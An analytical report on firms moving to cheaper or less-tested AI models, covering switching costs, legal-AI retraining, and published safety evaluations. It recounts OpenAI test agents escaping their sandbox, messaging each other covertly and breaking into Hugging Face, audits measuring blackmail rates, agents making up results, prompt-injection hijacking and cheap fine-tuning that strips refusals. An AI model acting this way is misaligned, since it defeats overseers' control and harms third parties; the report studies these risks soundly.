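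Thomson Reuters chose Tabular Analysis, a part of CoCounsel, for its own model because high-volume, structured review has a clear standard of accuracy, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). This is the kind of work that tends to move to a cheaper model first. The rest of CoCounsel still uses several models, each where it works best.

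Averaged over the company's benchmarks, Thomson scored 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.0% for the original Qwen model. On document processing, probably the closest category to Tabular Analysis, Thomson scored 79.7% and Opus 78.9%. On coding, Thomson scored 39.9%, well below Opus at 57.4% and slightly below Qwen. Thomson is therefore a reasonable choice for reviewing documents but a poor one for writing software, a difference that a single "parity" figure would not show.

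Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison, in which experts preferred Thomson's answers 58% of the time and Opus 4.8's 30%. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases while Opus had only the web, so the study is better evidence about the databases than about the models. Hron told LawNext that when four models had the same access to the company's content, they scored between 0.81 and 0.91, with Thomson at 0.89. This fairer test suggests that Thomson is competitive but not clearly better.

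The technical report includes safety results, which many benchmark announcements omit. Chen and colleagues gave each model 11,167 prompts meant to provoke failures such as invented facts, leaks of private data and help with harmful acts. With reasoning turned on, Thomson passed 93.35% and the original Qwen model passed 95.93%, so Thomson failed about 60% more often. Snowdon, an intermediate version that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London had retrained to change its values, passed only 78.83%. Hron had described that version as "ethically and politically de-biased and safe to use". The retraining raised political neutrality from 51.5% to 85.3% on the company's measure, but the model did worse on most other parts of the safety test.

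These results are published but not independent. Another AI model graded the answers, nobody checked its grades against human judgment, and the test didn't include attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as a general safety certification. Most of the prompts test safeguards and factual reliability, and only a small part test alignment properties, including 300 cases on whether the model oversteps its authority.

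### Harvey builds on Kimi K3

According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey is valued at $15.5 billion and had spent years sending customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had retrained with Fireworks AI. Harvey's investors include OpenAI, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, so OpenAI had helped fund a company that was developing a substitute for OpenAI's own models.

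Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, using roughly 150 Nvidia chips for two months. It rewarded the model for meeting the grading criteria and for using fewer tokens. Tenet passed 19.7% of LAB tasks that it had not seen in training, compared with 10.8% for the original Kimi K3, while the cost per task rose from $5.62 to $5.92. Excluding the cost of checking, the cost per finished task therefore fell from about $52 to $30.

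Other gains were smaller than they looked. On LAB's contract tasks, Tenet passed 11.3% and Kimi K3 passed 9.3%, a difference of one of the 50 tasks Harvey held back for testing. On a separate test of corporate law, Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0%. But Harvey notes in its appendix that the original Kimi K3 scores 67.5% when run in Harvey's software, so more than half of that gain came from the software around the model rather than the training.

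Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and still has to bring it into production. The saving could also shrink, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement with companies that sell Kimi K3 as a service and take in more than $20 million a year. Harvey's annualized revenue is above $350 million.

Harvey published its training method, legal scores and costs in detail, but no safety tests of Tenet. Fireworks AI reported none either. Tests of the original Kimi K3 would be only a partial substitute, because retraining can change how safely a model behaves. At Thomson Reuters, the safety pass rate fell by 17 points after one round of retraining, then regained most of the loss in later rounds. The company knew this only because it ran the same test on each version.

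## What it costs to switch models

Harvey and Thomson Reuters trained their own replacements for models they had been renting, which few firms would attempt. Renting a cheaper model is less work, but it still involves several steps, roughly in this order:

| Step | What the firm has to do | What a gateway changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | Connect its software to the new model | Removes nearly all the work |
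| Prompts | Rewrite standing instructions that suited the old model | Nothing |
| Agent tools | Check that the new model uses the firm's databases and other software correctly, and repair what breaks | Standardizes the format of requests, but not the model's behavior |
| Retesting | Run the new model on the firm's own work and judge the results | Makes the tests easier to run, but no easier to judge |
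| Security and legal review | Approve the developer and the company that runs the model | Can add work, because the gateway also handles the data |
| Contracts | Agree on prices and data terms, and notify customers where necessary | One account can cover many providers |
| Staff habits | Teach employees what the new model does well and badly | Nothing |

### The steps that gateways leave

For the first step in switching models, customers of Vercel, which sells a model gateway, only have to change the model's name in their application, according to Vercel's *How Do I Switch Models Without Rewriting My App?* GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has a similar arrangement for outages. Its *AI Gateway* procedure tells staff how to redirect AI features to another provider by editing a setting.

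Pan (2026), an engineer, estimates in *The Hidden Switching Costs of LLM Vendor Lock-In* that a common interface takes care of roughly 20% of switching costs, though this is a rough figure and not a measurement. Pan attributes the rest to problems such as prompts written around one model's formatting quirks and search indexes that stop working with a different model. A firm can avoid the index problem by keeping its old search model and replacing only the one that writes the answers.

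Prompts carry over from one model to another fairly well on average, but unpredictably. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimized for one model on other models. The prompts improved the second model's results in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts to the shortest version that still worked, then tried each one on six models. Most carried over, but in one setting the prompt for a Qwen model failed on all five others.

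A firm that looks only at average accuracy can also miss most of the changes in individual answers. When *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized prompts between models, accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 1.4% on average compared with the receiving model's usual prompt, but about one answer in ten changed.

Agents are harder to switch to a new model than chatbots because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed technology chiefs for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A year earlier, most firms had designed their applications to make switching models easy. By 2025, firms that had invested in instructions and guardrails for agents were more reluctant to switch. One executive said the company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, with pages of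 instructions for agents, and that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time.

Retraining a model ties a firm to it even more closely than writing prompts for it does. A firm can at least try its prompts on another model, but Harvey would have to repeat much of its two months of training to rebuild Tenet on a different base model.

The legal steps have minimum waiting times that better software can't shorten. GitLab must give 30 days' notice before it uses a new model host for customer-facing features. It also requires hosts to let customers keep ownership of what they send, and it considers how long a vendor has been in business.

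Staff habits became a problem when the US Department of Defense ordered its users in March 2026 to stop using Claude within six months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that recertifying systems could take months and that some users were stalling. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gives the longest estimate. Many of these users wanted to keep Claude, so they had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

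### Connecting is quick, but trust is slow

A firm can connect a new model in an afternoon and see immediately whether the connection works. Learning how the model behaves takes much longer, and the firm can start using it without doing so. Retesting is the easiest step to cut if a manager has promised savings by the end of the quarter.

Executives seem to underestimate the work of switching AI vendors. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*, reports a survey of 542 US executives by Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications. In the survey, 89% thought they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken significantly more effort than they expected. That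 figure doesn't separate failed migrations from difficult ones that succeeded, and the survey covers AI products in general as well as models. Zapier also benefits if firms worry about switching.

GitLab is one of the few firms that publish what they retest when they switch models. Its *Model Migration Process* allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider, such as the move from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7. This includes validation, testing and a staged rollout, with a focus on stability and performance. A move to a new provider, or to a new version that behaves very differently, takes one to two months. GitLab groups its checks of a new model under legal and compliance requirements, technical performance, and ease of deployment and use. None of these headings is about whether the model reports its own work honestly or stays within its authority.

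Vercel advises customers to try a new model on representative prompts or "shadow traffic", which means sending it copies of real requests without using its answers. This measures ordinary quality well but is much less useful for rare failures, because the rarer the failure, the more tests it takes to rule out. If a model handles 300 cases without a serious failure, the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it's below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for cases like the ones tested, and a model may behave differently when a task goes wrong or someone attacks it.

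The evidence is mixed on how much an agent's behavior changes when a firm switches models. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) ran the same agent on three open-weight models and measured how often it followed its rules after testers put it under pressure. It complied 97.1% of the time with Google's Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. The largest difference is 3.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 6.2, so switching models does not necessarily change behavior dramatically. But the agent broke its rules more than twice as often with GLM (6.2%) as with Gemma (2.9%).

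Protective instructions can lose much more of their effect. *AEGIS* (2025) developed prompts for detecting hidden malicious instructions using GPT-4.1 mini, then tested them on other models. The prompts caught 84% of attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 39% on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% on the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. These models are now old, but a firm that moved from mini to nano to save money would have lost most of the protection even though it kept the same developer and prompt.

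Retesting for rare failures may not pay for the firm, even when the total benefit to the firm and everyone else exceeds the cost. Suppose half of the $600,000 of switching work in the base example goes on these tests, or $100,000 a year over three years. At best, the tests would let the firm remove all the extra risk from the new model. The firm's share of the expected harm is $100,000 a year, so avoiding it would only cover the cost of the tests. Everyone else would gain the other $400,000 a year.

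### How many models firms use at once

A firm that uses several models has already done some of the work of switching. Demirer and colleagues studied this using Microsoft Azure records of how much each customer used each model. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms put over 90% of their use on a single model, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second one. They conclude that firms using more than one model were mostly experimenting rather than giving different tasks to different models.

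These figures probably understate how many firms used models from several developers. Azure sold mainly OpenAI models at the time, and a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as using one model.

By contrast, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that 81% of 100 large companies surveyed used at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But that figure includes models the firms were only testing, and the sample was not random. The survey does not contradict the Azure finding, because a company can try three families and still do nearly all its work with one.

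Firms also tend to add a second vendor instead of replacing the first. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) reports that about 79% of Anthropic's business customers in January also paid OpenAI. About 4% of each company's business customers canceled each month, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian found no sign that Anthropic was growing because firms were leaving OpenAI. Paying two vendors costs more at first, but it makes it easier to switch later because the firm has already approved both vendors and its staff know how to use them.

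### How often firms change vendors

In a July 2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers by Menlo Ventures (2025), only 11% of firms had changed vendors in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had not switched. Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. The survey is also well over a year old and predates the cost pressure of 2026.

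Firms switched models quickly when they stayed with the same vendor. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found the same pattern on OpenRouter a few months earlier, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on DeepSeek or GPT-4o.

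High switching costs are only one possible reason firms stayed with their models. Menlo found that firms chose models mainly for performance, so many may have stayed because they liked the models they had. Wang and colleagues give some more direct evidence for 2026, reporting that many firms still used older OpenAI models because these continued to "work well enough", and that switching costs were rising.

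Price changes also seem to move few customers between closed and open models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, covers 53 models over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk combined the models into 20 products, such as a developer's flagship models or its cheap ones. When the price of one product rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group (open or closed) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within the groups than between them, with a margin of error from 10 to 49 times.

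Every model on OpenRouter uses the same interface, so the work of connecting a new one can't explain this divide. The cost of retesting might, but so might differences in quality or company rules about which developers' models to use.

The exact ratio is less certain than the direction. Lisk had to assume how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter's main products, and assuming somewhat more raises the ratio to 52. Lisk's model also divides the market only into open and closed AI models. Open models tend to be cheaper, so if customers mainly choose between cheap and expensive models, some of that would show up as a divide between open and closed. Neither the open nor the closed group is the same as the group of less-scrutinized models.

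### Why heavy users move first

The saving from a cheaper model grows with the number of tokens a firm uses, but much of the switching cost does not. Rewriting a prompt, for example, takes the same time whether the firm uses it a thousand or a million times a day.

In the base example, the firm would keep $550,000 of the $800,000 saving after subtracting lost quality and its share of the expected harm, so it stays with its current model if switching costs more than $550,000 a year. A firm a tenth of the size would save only $80,000. If switching still costs $200,000 a year, the smaller firm would lose $120,000 a year by moving, even if the new model were just as good and safe. At that switching cost, a firm gains from moving once its AI bill exceeds about $364,000 a year, assuming quality losses and expected harm grow in proportion to the bill.

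Tinder's AI bill passed that point long ago. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, says that in January the dating company expected to spend about $1 million on AI for the year. By July, it was spending at an annual rate of $10 million. A switch that was not worth the trouble in January could easily have been worth it by July, and Tinder has started sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models.

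The same report says the telecom company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. At $0.68 per million, the average price Ramp found, that would cost about $11 million a year. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. Its chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, said the company moves a task if doing so causes no noticeable loss of accuracy. That test does not cover alignment properties.

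Whether switching is worthwhile depends less on a firm's total size than on how much it spends on each AI tool. A large company with hundreds of small tools may find few worth moving, because each has its own prompts and needs its own tests. By contrast, an application maker with a thousand small customers can switch once and spread the cost over all of them.

Firms that use models heavily also have more data for testing them. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models become an obvious option once a firm has enough traffic and data from its users. That data can also improve the firm's tests, if it takes the time to run them.

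### The same costs make it hard to leave

Once a firm has moved to a less-scrutinized model, switching costs discourage it from leaving, just as they discouraged it from leaving the old one. Suppose the firm in the base example later learns that the new model is riskier than it thought. It would not have switched if it had put the extra risk of a serious failure above 2.25% a year, because its share of the expected harm would have exceeded the $450,000 it otherwise gained. Switching back means giving up the $800,000 saving and paying another $200,000 a year in switching costs, while regaining only $150,000 in quality, so it makes sense only if the extra risk is above 4.25%. If the risk is between those two figures, the firm keeps a model it would not have adopted had it known the risk.

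The firm might not switch to a safer model at the same price either. If the safer model were equally good and had none of the extra risk, the firm would still have to spend $200,000 a year on switching to avoid $100,000 of expected harm, so it would keep its current model.

Returning to its previous model costs a firm less if it kept its old prompts and still uses that model for some tasks, and more if it has retrained the new model or let its old contract lapse.

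Developers eventually retire closed models, which forces customers to choose again and gives them an occasion to retest. A firm that holds a copy of an open-weight model can run it for as long as it likes. This protects the firm from unwanted changes, but the firm may never have to look at the model's behavior again.

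## How much testing different models have had

A firm that changes models can do less retesting if others have already published tests of the new one. Some models have long reports from the developer and outside testers, but for others the developer has published capability scores and nothing about safety. Since 2025, outside testers have filled part of that gap, mostly by checking whether a model will help with hacking or weapons.

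### What developers publish

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domains.

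| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The three companies that failed overall were xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France), so a developer's country is a poor predictor of its grade.

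The index grades companies, which makes it hard to use for choosing a model. OpenAI has one score for everything it sells, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Luna. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K3, is not among the nine companies graded. The index also grades companies on their whistleblowing policies, their military contracts and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which have little to do with how a model would handle insurance claims.

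The risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring testing, because it covers which dangers a company tests for and whether outsiders take part. The current harms grade combines scores on safety benchmarks with real incidents and a few other practices. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment but did better than Meta on current harms, which shows that a company can publish very little testing and still get reasonable results when others test its models. The grades don't show that the two companies' models are safer than Meta's, since the experts also marked Meta down for harm to children on its products.

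The institute's evidence sheets list what each company published about its flagship model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all reported tests related to biological or chemical weapons and to hacking. The institute found no such tests for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai gave GLM-5's score on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, but only as evidence of the model's skill.

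The companies that do publish also differ greatly. OpenAI's work on biological risk for GPT-5.5 has nine parts, including comparisons with PhD-level scientists, evaluations by outside organizations and a reward program for people who find jailbreaks. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 covers five areas of biological and chemical knowledge and gives the model no overall risk level.

A company that publishes nothing may still test its models, and the institute says it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them. China, for example, requires security assessments before deployment, although the institute found no binding national rule there that explicitly addresses the most extreme risks.

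Even the best-documented models have had little independent scrutiny. The experts noted that Anthropic had no independent audit and few outside testers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI said external testing finished only after a period of wide internal use.

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer promises to look for certain dangers and respond to them, so buyers shouldn't count it as a test either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

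### What governments have tested

The US testing center CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. Besides measuring the model's capabilities, CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack it while it worked as an agent and whether its safeguards stopped misuse, with mixed results.

For the hijacking test, CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that keeps searching for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

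CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building software attacks step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

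An insurer whose model reads invoices from strangers would care most about the hijacking result. The biology result matters a lot to the public but has little effect on the insurer's losses, because few of its staff or customers are likely to ask that kind of biology question.

Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards, so GLM-5.2 was clearly a less-scrutinized model before July 8. CAISI's report largely changed that for hijacking and misuse. It contains no tests of alignment properties, so it didn't help buyers who wanted to know whether GLM-5.2 would falsely report finishing a task.

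CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 had much worse results. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, were 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The 2025 and 2026 tests differ, so we can't use the figures to measure how much Chinese models improved. But a firm that judged GLM-5.2 by DeepSeek's old results would have greatly overestimated the risk of hijacking.

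Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment a week later, before anyone could download the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. It found Kimi K3 well behind the strongest US models but ahead of GLM-5.2. Its only finding about safeguards is that Kimi K3's did not stop the model from attempting attacks during the tests. The testers had switched off the US models' outer filters to measure their full ability, so the assessment can't show whether those models would have refused more often.

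China has outside testing too, but foreign buyers can learn little from it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". It didn't name the models in most of the results it reported, so a firm considering one of them usually can't tell that model's rating.

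### The few tests of alignment properties

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, from April 2026, is probably the most thorough outside test of a Chinese model's alignment properties. The researchers came from several universities, the research center Constellation and a fellowship program run by Anthropic. They compared Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

One part of the study was an automated behavioral audit, in which software puts a model through many invented situations and scores what it does. Clark reports in *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* that Kimi K2.5 scored substantially higher than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on misaligned behavior. It also flattered users more, followed harmful instructions from the firm deploying it more readily, and cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Clark thought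 its safety problems were less severe than DeepSeek V3.2's, and that alignment was where the Chinese and American models differed most. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but Kimi K2.5 also did worse than GPT-5.2, which Anthropic didn't make.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is a small audit of Moonshot's next model by a single researcher. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active, and on Together AI's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The audit includes a scenario in which the model can use blackmail to achieve its goal, which Agarwal ran 100 times in each setup, and a test of whether the model stays truthful when it has an incentive to lie.

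| Model | Blackmail (lower is better) | Honesty score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service | 4% | 0.94 |
| Kimi K3 on Together AI | 22–26% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98% | 0.43 |

The ranking was almost reversed on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did best, scoring 0.032 (lower is better), followed by Kimi K3 at 0.048, GPT-4o at 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.203. A buyer who judged safety only by the jailbreak test would have preferred the model that chose blackmail in nearly every run to the one that never did.

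The difference between 98% and zero is too large to be chance, but little can be read into the exact numbers. In each run, the model gave a single answer to an invented story and had no tools, and Kimi K3 often wrote that it was taking a test. A result of zero in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. In two other scenarios, about leaking information and letting someone die, Kimi K3 did nothing harmful in either setup.

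The UK government has done some alignment testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do the work. In a follow-up, AISI again detected no spontaneous sabotage, and the most recent models almost never refused. AISI still considered the results mixed, partly because a model might start sabotage in situations the tests did not cover. The tests were also limited to research coding at an AI company, which is rather different from work such as processing insurance claims.

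All five of these outside assessments of named Chinese models (DeepSeek's, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and two of Kimi K3) tested for misuse in some form. Only two tested alignment properties, and neither came from a government. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to test. A tester can send a model a list of harmful requests and count the refusals. To test alignment, the tester has to build a situation in which the model has a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, then decide whether what it did was misconduct or a mistake. Governments also care more about weapons and hacking than about whether a company's assistant cuts corners.

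Developers do some of the testing themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's index, experts praised Anthropic's tests for misalignment and found that Alibaba Cloud disclosed more about misaligned behavior in its models than comparable companies did. But Alibaba published nothing on weapons or hacking for its flagship model.

### What open weights make possible

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. Other testers can repeat the assessment on the same weights, and a firm that runs the model itself can test the version it will use.

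Outsiders depend on the developer for access to a closed model. This affected Agarwal's audit even though its subject was an open-weight model, because it used one OpenAI model to grade answers and tested another for comparison. Some of the questions concerned biology, and OpenAI revoked the auditor's access for prohibited biological use. Developers have good reasons to block such requests, but the same rule can stop legitimate testers.

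Open weights let outsiders test a model but don't guarantee that anyone will. Outside testers focus mostly on the best-known models and may not test a small developer's model or a firm's own retrained version at all.

Open-weight models have another disadvantage for a buyer who relies on published results, because different hosts run the same weights with different filters and settings. Agarwal found that these differences could change Kimi K3's results several-fold, though the setups differed in both filter and reasoning, so the audit can't separate the two effects. A firm that read the results from Moonshot's service and then rented Kimi K3 from another host could get a model that behaves quite differently. CAISI similarly warns that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service or an outside host might produce different results from its own.

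### The Hugging Face incident

Extensive testing doesn't guarantee good behavior. The clearest example so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

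The test asked the models to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not allowed, and a way to reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for the answers. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

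Several agents noted in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorized but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. This was an alignment failure, since nobody had asked the models to carry out the attack. OpenAI had searched at great length for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that kind of testing would not have found this failure.

The incident is weaker evidence about products on sale than the headlines suggested, because it happened inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards and was mainly caused by a research model that the company never meant to release. But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, repeated one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset.

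OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a firm that builds its own agent through the API writes its own instructions and may not get the full benefit.

Much of what buyers know about the incident comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI also let outside investigators work at the company for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. OpenAI says the agents had left their first message in May, and that one of its teams had noticed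 some of the activity later that month.

It was not the only case. The research organization METR has recorded 44 incidents of misbehavior by leading developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents worked against what their users wanted, while others escaped from tests or made up results. These developers' models are also among the most heavily used and closely watched, so incident counts can't show whose models are safest. A model with no reported incidents may be well behaved, or it may have few users and nobody checking for problems.

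### Why fine-tuning weakens earlier results

Many firms fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on examples from their own work. The result is a different model from the one that others tested. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely, but the same weights also determine when the model refuses a request or reports that it hasn't finished a job. If the new examples include none of those situations, the training doesn't reward the model for still handling them well. For example, an insurer could train a model on thousands of completed claims and unintentionally teach it to decide every claim, even when a document is missing.

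In the evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an expert deliberately cut the model's refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%, according to Clark. The retraining took about ten hours and less than $500 worth of computing. A buyer who relied on the original result would have badly misjudged the retrained model.

The retrained Kimi K2.5 also kept nearly all of its capabilities. Ordinary quality checks can therefore miss the loss of a safeguard, so a firm with no bad intentions could remove one without noticing. If it tests only whether its retrained model reads contracts correctly, it might see better scores than before and conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

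Thomson Reuters' experience is a better guide to what would happen at most firms than the fall from 100% to 5%, because most firms aren't trying to remove safeguards. Its model lost 17 points on a safety test in one round of retraining and later regained most of them. Retraining can therefore make a model better or worse, and the firm has to measure which. Both examples mainly concern refusals and similar safeguards, and there is much less evidence on how ordinary fine-tuning affects alignment properties.

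NVIDIA offers Kimi K2.5 to its customers and tells them that fine-tuned models need more testing, with data from the intended use, before deployment. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for a new model and for any "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the evidence sheets in the index. But a company such as Harvey, which retrained Kimi K3 for legal work, is unlikely to count as a large frontier developer.

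Harvey could find out what its retraining changed by running Agarwal's tests on its own version of Kimi K3, in the software its customers use. It would also need tests based on legal work, such as one that checks whether the model reports that it couldn't find a document, because the published tests don't cover that.

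## Why buyers may give alignment too little weight

Harvey would have to pay for those tests, but its clients and the people on the other side of their cases would get part of the benefit. Many firms that choose a model are in a similar position. They may be unable to tell whether a model behaves well, even after using it, and other people may bear much of the harm if they choose badly.

### Hidden quality

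*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones, using the example of used cars. Owners learn over time whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon"), but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average car on sale gets worse.

In an invented version for AI, a tested model costs $4.50 to supply and is worth $6 to buyers, because its developer found problems and fixed them. An untested model costs $1 to supply and is worth $2. Half of the models are tested. Buyers who can't tell which ones expect an average value of $4 and won't pay more than that. Developers of tested models would lose at least 50 cents on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then pay at most $2 for the untested models that remain, although they would have paid more than $4.50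 for a model they knew had been tested.

If a share s of the models are tested, buyers will pay up to $2 + $4s, which covers the cost of the tested model only if at least 62.5% of the models are tested.

In Akerlof's own example, no cars are sold at all. Cars are worth anything from 0 to 2 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price p, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't buy at any price.

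Some of these assumptions fit AI badly. Buyers can look up whether a developer has published a system card, so testing itself isn't hidden. They have much more trouble judging whether the tests were good and how the model will behave in their own system. Developers with good results have a reason to publish them, so buyers can treat silence as a bad sign. Disclosure is less informative if developers choose which results to show.

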